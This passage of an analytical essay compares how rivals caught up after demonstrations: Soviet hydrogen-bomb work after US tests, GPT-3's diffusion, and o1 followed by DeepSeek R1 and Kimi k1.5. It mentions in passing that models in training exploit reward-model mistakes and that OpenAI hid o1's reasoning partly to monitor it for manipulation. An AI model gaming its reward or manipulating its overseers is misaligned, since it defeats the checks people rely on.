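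Beria misread what little he had heard. On 2 December 1952 he wrote that, judging from certain data, the Americans had conducted tests "related to devices of this type", meaning the layer cake. He sent Kurchatov to tell the designers to make every effort to finish it. Mike therefore increased the pressure to complete the existing Soviet design and did not prompt a search for another.

The government had ordered a test of the layer cake for March 1953, but the designers were not ready until August. The bomb exploded on 12 August with a force of about 400,000 tons of TNT, one twenty-fifth that of Mike. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) puts the gap between corresponding American and Soviet tests at three years. It rejects the often-quoted figure of about ten months, which counts from Mike to the August test, because the two designs were so different. *Soviet Thermonuclear Development* credits the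 American physicist Herbert York with showing that the 1953 device was not a superbomb. Goncharov replies that it was the first thermonuclear device built as a bomb that an aircraft could carry. That was a real achievement, but the Soviet Union still took three years to match the two-stage idea.

### The argument over the fallout

Hirsch and Mathews argued that the Mike test may have revealed how a hydrogen bomb worked, as well as that one could be built. Its fallout contained heavy elements that form only when uranium absorbs many neutrons very quickly. A competent laboratory could have inferred from their proportions that the fusion fuel had been highly compressed, which Bethe called the "key to the whole business". American scientists discovered two new elements, einsteinium and fermium, in the fallout and published the results.

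Some American advisers had worried about this before the test. Vannevar Bush urged the secretary of state to postpone it, and later testified that he was sure the test had helped the Soviets. His reason was that American scientists had learned a good deal from the debris of the first Soviet atomic bomb, including its type and how it was built. Oppenheimer also expected the Soviets to learn a lot from Mike.

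Hirsch and Mathews also had a British example from Bethe, who told them that British scientists had said in 1960 that they found the secret of compression in debris the Americans gave them from the 1955 Soviet test. This is one man's memory of a conversation nearly thirty years earlier, but Bethe was an expert with no obvious reason to invent it. If he remembered correctly, capable observers learned a central part of the method from a demonstration.

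Bethe thought the Soviets would have needed about three years to study the debris from the Mike test and build a bomb, but he admitted that he could not prove they had done so. Hirsch and Mathews also wrote that they did not know whether the Soviets had. A Soviet physics journal translated their article in 1991 in the hope of a response from the country's own weapons designers. The response came in 1996 with *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* (Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov), an account by veterans of Soviet weapons work. Khariton and Smirnov had already disputed Western claims about the hydrogen bomb in a lecture, printed as *Soviet scientists speak out* (1993). According to Holloway, Goncharov's history provides evidence that the Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from Mike.

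These veterans, Goncharov included, had their own reputations to defend, as in the dispute over the atomic bomb. A top-secret report from Kurchatov's laboratory, *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands* (Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues, 1955), is better evidence, because its writers were reporting to their superiors and had no reason to hide a success from them. The report describes a study of American tests in the spring of 1954 as the first comprehensive Soviet collection of radioactive dust.

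Soviet scientists had collected only faint traces from Mike, in March 1953, four months after the explosion. The traces had a radioactivity of about half a microcurie, but the laboratory said a thorough isotopic analysis required about 50. Uranium-237, one of the laboratory's best markers of a thermonuclear explosion, has a half-life of less than seven days, so less than one part in 200,000 would have been left after four months.

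In 1954 the laboratory tried much harder, flying aircraft with special filters 390,000 kilometres over the Soviet Union and China. The clouds they sampled were about a hundred times thinner than expected. The chemists could tell that three of the American bombs were thermonuclear, but they also concluded that all three resembled the layer cake, the design that Soviet physicists were about to surpass. If the designers had relied on this analysis, it might have encouraged them to stay with the wrong design.

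Emanuel got further in another Soviet report, *Regarding the Nature of the fallout path of the Hydrogen Bomb*, inferring the general type of one of the 1954 bombs from fallout data and drawing on official sources that included a report by the US Atomic Energy Commission. Soviet scientists could therefore learn something about how a bomb worked from its physical traces, but there is no sign that they got the idea of the two-stage bomb this way.

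The strongest evidence against a leak is a letter from November 1955, which Holloway describes in his interview. Kurchatov and Khariton, with the chief of the general staff and the minister for the atomic industry, asked the party leadership to set a date for testing a new principle. They wrote that they did not know whether the Americans had the same idea, but thought it probable because of the power of the American explosions. Kurchatov ran the laboratory that analysed the debris, and Khariton ran the one that designed the bomb. If American fallout had given their scientists the idea, both men would have known that the Americans had it.

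Bush and Oppenheimer were right that debris can reveal how a bomb works, but they overestimated the Soviet Union's ability to learn from it in 1952. The United States had been collecting debris from Soviet tests since 1949. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the Soviet Union had physicists who could have applied the knowledge, but it did not yet have the aircraft and methods to collect the debris.

### The spring of 1954

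Soviet physicists were already looking for a two-stage design before Mike. Sakharov had suggested in 1949 that an atomic bomb might compress the layer cake, and from 1952 his colleague Viktor Davidenko pressed the theorists to work on the idea. But some of them were still working on the Tube. The stolen papers had misled the Soviet project, and so did a hasty recommendation by Sakharov. In November 1953 the government ordered the more powerful version of the layer cake he had recommended, but it soon showed little promise.

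In January 1954 Zeldovich and Sakharov sent Khariton a sketch of a two-stage bomb. They had the general arrangement but no effective way to compress the fuel. According to Goncharov, the theorists expected such enormous difficulties that they had lost their enthusiasm.

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a very powerful bomb, Bravo, and this time reports of the explosion convinced Soviet scientists that the Americans had an effective method. They had just shown that the Tube could not work, and a single-stage bomb like the layer cake could not produce such an explosion, so they concluded that the bomb must have two stages. They reviewed everything they knew and found the missing mechanism in March or April.

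This case fits Wiener's argument more closely than Hiroshima did. The theorists had a nearly complete approach and had begun to doubt it, and then learned that the problem could be solved. But the news helped so quickly because they had already ruled out the alternatives. Goncharov calls their decision to abandon the Tube, made before Bravo, the pivotal event in redirecting their effort. They might have found the mechanism later in 1954 without any American test. York thought it very probable that the Soviets would have had their bomb "very much later" if the United States had not tested, but that is hard to reconcile with how close they were in January.

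| Step | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Finds that the Super cannot work | 1950 | December 1953 to early 1954 |
| Finds the two-stage idea | Early 1951 | March or April 1954 |
| Tests a two-stage device | 1 November 1952 | 22 November 1955 |
| Time from idea to test | About 20 months | About 20 months |

The Soviet Union took no longer than the United States to turn the idea into a test. Its designers could reuse the fusion fuel and calculation methods they had developed for the layer cake. The bomb they tested in November 1955 released 1.6 megatons, after they had deliberately halved its power to protect people living in the area. Almost the entire three-year lag came from finding the idea later, and about seventeen months of that delay came after Mike had proved such a bomb possible.

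The designers of the first Soviet atomic bomb had to wait for plutonium, but the hydrogen bomb's schedule depended on finding a workable idea, which more miners or builders could not have sped up.

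## GPT-3 and the models that followed it

The first well-studied case from AI is GPT-3, a model that reads and writes text. The American company OpenAI published a paper on it on 28 May 2020 but withheld the training software and the model weights, which anyone would need to run the model. Unlike the Soviet designers of the hydrogen bomb, who lacked an idea, OpenAI's rivals knew the main ideas and some of them had the machines, but few believed that the result would be worth the money. DeepMind, a London laboratory that belongs to Google's parent company, had trained a better model within seven months. The first successful deliberate copy of GPT-3 took almost two years.

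The main study of GPT-3 and the models that followed it covers little after September 2022, so the lags it found don't show how quickly companies catch up in 2026.

### What GPT-3 showed

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. During training it does this across a huge collection of writing, and a procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's numbers, called parameters or weights, to reduce its errors. GPT-3 had nearly the same design as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-2, but it had 175 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion and took over a hundred times as much computing power, or compute, to train.

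Before GPT-3, developers usually had to train a language model further on thousands of examples of each new task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that GPT-3 could often do a new task from a written instruction and a few examples. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, it scored 76 per cent without examples and 86 per cent with them. The previous best was 68 per cent. Other researchers had noted that doubling a model's size had recently improved results on this test by only 1.5 per cent, and concluded that ever larger models and datasets were "not the path forward". GPT-3 still did poorly on some other tests, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

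OpenAI had published part of the reason to expect this four months earlier. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, falls smoothly as the model, its training data and the compute grow. For compute the relation has the form

*L* ≈ *k* × *C*<sup>−*b*</sup>

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the compute, and *k* and *b* are positive constants. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the loss by the same percentage. A reader could infer that a much larger model would predict text better, but not whether better prediction would let it translate or write software. GPT-3 supplied that evidence.

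### A dull paper and a popular product

For *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane interviewed OpenAI employees about the release of GPT-3. One said that they had delayed the paper by some months out of concern about the race towards more powerful AI. The delay made them nervous, because a competitor might publish first. When they did publish, the employee said, they put out "just a really big, dull paper", and OpenAI did not announce it on its blog.

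The dull presentation kept public interest low for about six weeks, with Google searches for GPT-3 at one or two per cent of their later peak. But in June OpenAI had begun offering GPT-3 as a commercial service, which customers could use over the internet without receiving the weights. Early customers posted their results, and examples of GPT-3 writing working software drew the most attention. Specialists had had the proof since May, but the publicity came from these demonstrations, which anyone could judge. Searches peaked in the week of 19 July.

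Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the volunteer research group EleutherAI, told Shevlane that before GPT-3 people had widely considered scaling "a very silly thing to do", and that OpenAI had destroyed this useful prejudice. EleutherAI's *Why release a large language model* says that more than 99 per cent of the damage was done the moment the GPT-3 paper appeared, and repeats an old line about the atomic bomb, "The only secret was that it was possible". *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) had already argued in response to the previous model that the hard part of technology is usually showing that a problem can be solved.

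Neither the 99 per cent nor Wiener's fifty per cent is a measurement, and EleutherAI was defending its plan to give away a model like GPT-3. It also argued that the paper had shown how simple such a model was to build, which is information about the method as well as proof that it works.

### Cottier's case studies

The fullest account of what followed GPT-3 is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Ben Cottier (2022). Cottier spent about 500 hours on it, using public sources and interviewing or emailing about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He wrote nine case studies, covering GPT-3 and eight similar models, two of which were clearly weaker.

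He separately counted other developers' "GPT-3-like" models, which he defined as models that predict text, use all their parameters for every prediction, and took at least 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations to train. Nine appeared before the first successful copy. They included DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, Google's PaLM, HyperCLOVA from the South Korean company Naver, and Jurassic-1-Jumbo from AI21 Labs in Israel. All nine were variations on GPT-3, probably because researchers gain more from a new result than from repeating an old one. Their developers did not make the weights widely available.

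| Event | Date | Months after the GPT-3 paper |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind finishes training Gopher | December 2020 | 7 |
| Naver announces HyperCLOVA | May 2021 | 12 |
| DeepMind announces Gopher | December 2021 | 18 |
| EleutherAI releases a model with 20 billion parameters | February 2022 | 20 |
| Meta releases OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3 | May 2022 | 23 |

DeepMind announced Gopher in *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021), a year after training it, so anyone who relied on public announcements would have greatly overestimated OpenAI's lead. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarized an October 2020 workshop whose participants estimated that developers had perhaps six to nine months before others could reproduce their results. That estimate was about right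 for DeepMind but far too short for everyone else.

Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most helped other developers, followed by free compute from sponsors and then free software for training large models. The main obstacle was getting enough compute, followed by finding people with expertise in machine learning and engineering.

### Was GPT-3 eleven months early?

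To judge what difference GPT-3 made, Cottier first estimated when the field would have expected such a model. He combined three estimates.

| Basis of the estimate | Months after May 2020 | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trend in training compute | 25 | 0.3 | 7.5 |
| The same trend, allowing for unusually large projects | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| One researcher's opinion | 12 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
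| Weighted average | | | 10.9 |

He concluded that GPT-3 had come 11 months early, with a 90 per cent interval of 5 to 17 months.

The 25-month figure is an average of five trend lines, which gave answers between 9 and 75 months. Cottier excluded the 75-month line as an outlier when he calculated the margin of error, but he kept it in the average, where it contributes 7.5 of the 25 months. Without it, the average would fall to about 19 months and the final result to about 9. Cottier also conceded that this method predicts when a typical notable model would reach GPT-3's compute, whereas experts would have expected the most expensive model to reach it sooner.

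The two-month estimate deals with that problem. Cottier judged by eye from a graph that models using ten times the trend's compute were common, so he looked for the date when the trend would reach a tenth of GPT-3's compute. He thought this rough method came closest to what he wanted to know and gave it half the total weight. If he was right to prefer it, GPT-3 was hardly early.

The third estimate comes from an offhand remark by a researcher at an AI safety laboratory, who thought GPT-3 had probably led other laboratories to pursue larger models about a year sooner. The remark is an opinion about GPT-3's effect, not about when anyone had expected it. Cottier gave all three estimates a margin of ten months either way, but he thought the final interval should probably be wider because the first two share their data.

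### The push at DeepMind and Google

Cottier's best guess was that knowledge of GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months, with a 90 per cent interval of 1 to 18 months. He reached this estimate by adjusting the 11 months by judgement. The researcher's remark therefore counts twice, once in the 11 months and again as evidence for the speed-up.

The insiders disagreed about how much GPT-3 had changed. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019 and worked on Gopher. He told Cottier that colleagues had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Iulia Turc, a former Google software engineer, found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not surprising. She thought someone else would inevitably have reached its scale, but could not guess when, or whether Google would have made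 it a priority.

In *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, former DeepMind employee Jonathan Godwin writes that the laboratory had the people and money to build it first, but the benefit was "in no way clear in 2019". Academic reviewers tended to dismiss such work as just engineering, and DeepMind judged itself by its publications in leading journals, so it had little reason to invest heavily in it. Cottier likewise concluded that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and compute, and lacked only the insight that such models were so useful and would predictably improve with size.

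These accounts make it likely that GPT-3 led DeepMind to train larger models sooner, but they are little help in judging whether it was one month sooner or eighteen. The dates are consistent with either. DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020, and Meta later had a trained copy of GPT-3 only 78 days after starting its project. DeepMind therefore had time to change its plans after reading the GPT-3 paper, though it had started some of the work earlier.

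### What came with the proof

Brown and colleagues demonstrated GPT-3 and published much of the method at the same time, whereas the United States released the Smyth Report after the attack on Hiroshima. Their paper gave the number of layers in the model, the training settings, and the proportions of web pages, books and encyclopedia articles in the data. Cottier estimated that publishing all the settings saves a copier about 8 per cent of the compute, with a range of 1 to 20 per cent.

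He estimates that the training software OpenAI withheld would also have saved little time, about two months (one to six) for EleutherAI and about two weeks (one to six) for Meta. If these guesses are right, learning what GPT-3 could do helped DeepMind more than the withheld software would have helped Meta. But the software would have helped so little partly because the chipmaker NVIDIA had been giving away a similar tool since 2019. A rival without that tool or the published settings would have gained less from learning what GPT-3 could do.

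At least two developers at leading laboratories agreed in conversation with Cottier that news of unpublished models sometimes leaks. He could not tell whether DeepMind and Google had reacted to inside knowledge, the paper, the July publicity or some mixture.

That makes it hard to justify ranking publicity first, at least for the leading companies, and Cottier was very uncertain whether it had strongly influenced their decisions. The case is somewhat better for the volunteers. *EleutherAI* (2022), the group's own retrospective, dates its start to July 2020, the month of the publicity, though the shared month does not show that the publicity came first. It gives the group's original aim as a public replication of GPT-3. In VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*, Leahy said the idea had begun as something of a joke. He took GPT-3 as strong evidence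 that developers might build powerful models "with nothing more than our current techniques".

### Compute in the place of uranium

EleutherAI wanted to copy GPT-3 from its first day but did not have the chips. Google lent it some through a program for researchers, but not nearly enough, and in December 2020 the group was ready to give up. Then CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency-mining company that wanted to rent out computing power, offered free use of its hardware in return for help testing it. In April 2021 Leahy told Shevlane that CoreWeave had ordered hundreds of chips and that a worldwide shortage was delaying them. EleutherAI had argued that if volunteers could build a GPT-3 then "just about anyone can", but it never built one. The model it finally released had about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3.

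Money was also a problem. Cottier estimated that the final training run of GPT-3 cost 12 million dollars in compute (5 to 33 million), and that experiments and failed attempts brought the total to 49 million (15 to 130 million). For a typical model of this kind, compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries (3 to 81 times). Huawei is a large company, but the developers of its PanGu-α model, which had more parameters than GPT-3, apparently stopped training it too early, possibly because they ran out of money.

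In August 1945 the Soviet Union had neither a firm commitment to building a bomb nor enough uranium, and finding and processing the ore took years after Stalin had decided to go ahead. DeepMind already had its equivalent of uranium and needed nothing comparable to a mine or a reactor, so a demonstration that persuaded its managers could have an effect within months. More conviction would not have helped EleutherAI, or Kurchatov during the war, because they lacked the resources.

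Before GPT-3, people doubted that a model with 175 billion parameters would be worth the price, though few doubted that a company could train one if it paid for the compute. In the earlier formula, GPT-3 therefore mainly raised *V*, the value of having such a model. Stalin, too, had probably underestimated the bomb's value more than the chance that it would work. But he also had to respond to a threat to his country, whereas OpenAI's rivals risked losing customers and prestige.

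Unlike uranium, compute was quickly getting cheaper. Meta's final training run cost about 1.7 million dollars, a seventh of Cottier's figure for OpenAI's, partly because a newer NVIDIA chip could be up to six times as efficient as the one OpenAI had used. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the cost of compute would protect GPT-3 from copying for "a year, at best".

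## OpenAI's o1 and the reasoning models that followed it

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had published GPT-3's size and training settings, but it gave no such details for o1 and hid most of what the model wrote while working. Of the AI cases, o1 comes closest to showing that something could be done without revealing how. Four months later two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, presented models that did about as well as o1 at competition mathematics and published accounts of how they had trained them.

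### What the announcement disclosed

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes on the way to an answer. Researchers had known since 2022 that models solve more problems when prompted to think step by step. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write more useful chains of thought. In this kind of training, the model makes many attempts, a program rewards the successful ones, and training makes similar attempts more likely.

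The AIME is a fifteen-question exam for the best high-school mathematics students in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved an average of 74 per cent of the 2024 problems, while GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 12 per cent.

The announcement also named the technique, large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought. Two graphs showed AIME scores rising steadily, one with more training and the other with more computation per answer. OpenAI published sample chains of thought from o1-preview, the early version it released that day. The company said training had taught the model to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when one failed.

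The graphs were probably the most valuable part for a rival deciding how much to spend, because they indicated that the technique worked and that more compute would keep improving the results. The scaling laws of 2020 had done much the same for ordinary training.

OpenAI did not explain how its program scored the attempts, whether it graded single steps or only final answers, where the problems came from, or how much compute the training took. The AIME score rose to 93 per cent when a "learned scoring function" ranked 1,000 answers to each problem, a detail that could even have misled rivals by suggesting that o1's success depended on elaborate selection. OpenAI's (2024) system card for o1, a safety report published that December, added little about training beyond a general description of the data. Like the Smyth Report, these documents identified a route that worked but left out the engineering.

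Users saw only a summary of each chain of thought. OpenAI said it hid the raw text because it wanted to monitor it for signs of manipulation, which meant not training the model to make it presentable. It also cited user experience and "competitive advantage". In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison (2024) took the last reason to mean that OpenAI did not want competitors to train their own models on o1's reasoning. He disliked paying for text he could not read, and he expected other laboratories to start replicating the results anyway.

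### The followers

| Date | Event | Time after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI announces o1 and releases o1-preview | – |
| 16 November 2024 | Moonshot unveils K0-math | 9 weeks |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek opens a preview of R1 | 10 weeks |
| 5 December 2024 | OpenAI releases the full o1 | 12 weeks |
| December 2024 | Google releases Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | About 3 months |
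| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 and Moonshot presents Kimi k1.5 | About 4 months |

DeepSeek (2024) announced that its preview matched o1-preview on the AIME and another mathematics test. Unlike OpenAI, it let users read the model's chain of thought. A post from the same day, *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, judged the model weaker than o1-preview outside mathematics and coding. Its writer had thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind and now did not know what to think. Moonshot's K0-math was less impressive, reaching 83 per cent of the AIME score of o1-mini, the smaller version of o1, in the company's own tests, according to KrASIA's *Scaling law remains valid but priorities are shifting says Moonshot AI founder*.

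The November models had an easier target than the January ones, because o1-preview solved only 45 per cent of the AIME problems. By January, Kimi k1.5 was solving 77.5 per cent and R1 79.8 per cent. Both had clearly caught up with o1 on this kind of problem, but their small leads over its original score mean little, since each is less than one question on a fifteen-question exam.

These lags are measured from OpenAI's announcement, but OpenAI must have had the model for some time before that, so its real lead was longer. Similarly, DeepMind's Gopher existed for a year before anyone outside the company heard of it. Rumours about o1, under the codename "strawberry", had circulated before September, so rivals may have had some warning.

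### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek began with V3-Base, a language model with 671 billion parameters that had learned to predict text but had no further training in answering questions. The company first applied reinforcement learning directly to this model and called the result R1-Zero. The procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) repeats four steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, each with its reasoning first.
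2. A program checks every answer, by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running computer code on test cases. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and a separate reward encourages the required layout.
3. The program scores each answer against the other 15.
4. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with positive scores become more likely and answers with negative scores less likely.

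The score in the third step, called the group-relative advantage, is

*A*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

where *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is the reward for answer *i*, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all 16 rewards. Suppose four answers are correct, and ignore the reward for layout. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer scores 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58.

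| Correct answers out of 16 | Score of each correct answer | Score of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

A rare success on a hard question therefore has a larger effect than one more success on an easy question. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question because no answer is better than the others. To keep training stable, the procedure limits how much each update can change the model and penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

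DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, and the model wrote about 5.3 million answers, or about 16 per question. Its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. DeepSeek rewarded only correct answers and the right layout, yet the chains of thought became much longer, with more checking and more alternative approaches.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples and then applied reinforcement learning. It followed this with a round of training on about 800,000 examples, most of them correct answers from an earlier stage of the same model, and a last round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless replies.

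### Moonshot's version

Moonshot's method, described in *Kimi k1.5* (2025), also samples several answers, checks them automatically and compares each reward with the group's average. It does not divide by the standard deviation, and it uses a different rule for updating the model. Moonshot trained on images as well as text and started with a small set of worked examples, a step that DeepSeek skipped for R1-Zero but used for R1.

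Moonshot also did more to limit long answers and guessing. Within each group of answers, its formula gives short correct ones a bonus of up to half a point and long ones a penalty of up to half a point, before weighting. The company left out multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right for the wrong reasons, and any general question whose answer the model could guess within eight tries without reasoning. DeepSeek kept 22,000 multiple-choice questions in R1's training data.

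Neither company used three more complicated techniques that many researchers had thought promising. Tree search systematically explores many branches of a solution, as the Go program AlphaGo does with moves. A value function estimates how likely an unfinished answer is to succeed. A process reward model grades each reasoning step instead of the final answer.

DeepSeek had tried two of these, tree search and process reward models. The supplement to its Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), explains why they failed. Tree search works in board games because the number of possible moves is limited, but text can continue in vastly more ways. A process reward model needs a definition of a single reasoning step and a reliable way to tell whether the step is right. The model in training also learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

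Moonshot objected to value functions on theoretical grounds. A value function would penalize a wrong step even if the model later noticed the mistake and recovered, and Moonshot wanted its model to learn to recover. DeepSeek similarly noted that predicting success from a partial answer is hard when the model may later revise it.

Two companies published much the same simple method in the same month. This fits Smyth and Tolman's assumption that competent scientists could work out a good deal once they knew that a project had succeeded. It proves that rivals could reach similar results without knowing how OpenAI had done it, but not that OpenAI trained o1 in the same way.

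They could also do so cheaply. Training R1 cost the equivalent of $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. These figures cover only training, not the whole research effort, but none of the work was comparable to opening a mine. The base model may have determined when R1 came out. DeepSeek could not have trained R1 before V3-Base existed, however early it had learned the method, and it released V3 in December 2024, a month before R1.

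### What the companies had begun before o1

DeepSeek researchers had published the group-relative scoring method, later a central part of R1's training, in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI showed with o1 what such training could do. They presented it then as a way to simplify an existing algorithm and save resources.

The supplement to the Nature paper also describes an experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2024. Reinforcement learning produced a version that solved 22.3 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems, against 7.9 per cent for the standard version. DeepSeek's wording leaves it unclear whether the experiment took place before o1's release or only used a model from before then. Its stated purpose was to rule out the possibility that the model had been trained on o1's reasoning, and using a model that predated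 o1 would be enough for that. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek had begun this work before o1's release.

Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, told reporters at the launch of K0-math that his company had been "working on reinforcement learning from early on". He gave a reason unrelated to o1. Developers had nearly used up the good text on the internet, he said, so adding compute to ordinary training no longer solved the problem, while reinforcement learning let a model generate its own data. But Yang was speaking two months after o1's release, to promote a model that Moonshot had tested against o1, and he had an interest in presenting the work as his company's own idea.

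Moonshot's technical report cites OpenAI's 2024 work where it proposes using reinforcement learning to train a model to write chains of thought. Its summary says earlier published work on reinforcement learning for language models "has not produced competitive results". Moonshot's researchers thus knew the idea from the literature but had little reason, based on the published record, to expect o1's results.

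The idea was common. Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* calls the combination of language models with AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning "a holy grail for many leading AI labs". In STaR, a 2022 method, a model wrote chains of thought and then trained on the ones that led to correct answers, which is similar to what DeepSeek did. But the literature also contained tree search, process rewards and several other ideas that looked at least as good as the one that worked. OpenAI's announcement raised confidence in reinforcement learning on chains of thought, though it did not rule out using the other techniques as well.

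### The accusation of copying

Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, is the closest AI counterpart to stealing a bomb design. Khariton's designers had the drawings and still had to wait for plutonium, but a model's outputs are themselves training material, so they transfer some of its ability directly. A rival also doesn't need an agent inside the company, since anyone can buy access to the model.

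DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a model with 32 billion parameters for more than 10,000 steps, after which it solved 47 per cent of the AIME problems. A model of the same size trained on R1's outputs, without any reinforcement learning, solved 72.6 per cent. For a company with a small model, training it on a better model's outputs was cheaper and more effective than repeating the research. But DeepSeek added that going beyond human intelligence might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

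In January 2025 the press reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. Hiding o1's raw chain of thought made this harder, but a rival could still ask o1 for long worked solutions and train on those, as some researchers did.

DeepSeek answered in September 2025, when Nature published the paper. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They conceded that the web pages used to train V3-Base contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have picked up some knowledge from them indirectly. DeepSeek said it had not deliberately added such text in the final phase of that training.

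Nobody outside DeepSeek can fully check this, because the company released the weights but not the training data. A critic of the Nature paper complained in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* that its main text describes the data in a single sentence. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that the denial was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face and one of the paper's referees, could not be completely sure, but he said that other laboratories had tried the recipe and that it seemed good enough to work without OpenAI's examples.

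Tunstall's argument is the best available because it does not depend on trusting DeepSeek. Computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati made a related point in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, saying that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", which let others verify and improve its algorithms. If outsiders can get large gains from reinforcement learning alone, R1 could have succeeded without copying, though this does not prove that DeepSeek copied nothing.

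AI-written text on the web is harder to dismiss. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen reasoning that the model already produces occasionally, and V3-Base may have learned some of it from ChatGPT's answers. The experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B reduces this worry but does not remove it. That model dates from August 2024, so it cannot have been trained on o1's reasoning, but it may well have been trained on answers by earlier OpenAI models. It also scored only 22 per cent, far below R1-Zero's 78.

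Distillation therefore probably played at most a supporting part. The literature explains why both companies could act so quickly, and o1 gave them a reason to put large resources behind one idea out of many. It is uncertain how much time o1 saved them. DeepSeek already had the scoring method and was building a strong base model, so it might have produced something like R1 later in 2025 without any example. But both companies launched their first reasoning models within ten weeks of the announcement and compared them with OpenAI's, so o1 very likely affected their plans.

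### Why nobody had scaled the idea earlier

The method is so simple that it is surprising nobody published it at this scale in 2023. Part of the explanation is that it failed in small experiments. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on the AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves. The company saw large gains only with models of 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters. A university group with a small budget could have tested the same idea on small models, seen it fail, and reasonably given up.

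Weak models may also fail because of the scoring formula, which lets a model learn from a group of answers only if at least one is correct and at least one is wrong. If a model solves a problem one time in six, a group of 16 answers will include a correct one about 95 per cent of the time. If it solves the problem one time in a hundred, that happens only about 15 per cent of the time, and most of the computation is wasted.

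Size cannot be the whole explanation, since GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and the small Qwen2-Math-7B did improve. Training on mathematics seems to matter as well. According to DeepSeek, V3-Base could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from because it had been trained on a large amount of mathematical text and computer code.

The effect was also hard to see with standard tools. PPO, the usual algorithm for reinforcement learning on language models, needs a value function that is typically about as large as the model. In DeepSeek's comparison on a mathematics test, PPO did much worse than the group method at the default value of one setting, but nearly as well after careful tuning. PPO's usual penalty for drifting from the reference model also accumulates with every word, so researchers who kept the defaults may have discouraged the long chains of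 thought they needed.

The usual order of training may have been another obstacle. Developers normally trained a model on human-written answers before applying reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek argues that such answers often leave out the checking and reconsidering that a model needs to learn. Developers also had less reason to look for an alternative while ordinary training kept improving their models. Yang said that from the early language models to GPT-4, the main problem had been how to scale, and that neither the algorithms nor the data had posed a fundamental difficulty.

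Under these conditions, knowing that o1 worked could have helped a great deal. A team whose 7-billion-parameter model had failed to improve would have had much more reason to try a far larger one if it had seen OpenAI's graphs. Whether this happened at DeepSeek depends on when its small models failed, and *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* dates those experiments only to the "initial phase" of the work.

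## Claude Mythos and the cryptography findings of 2026

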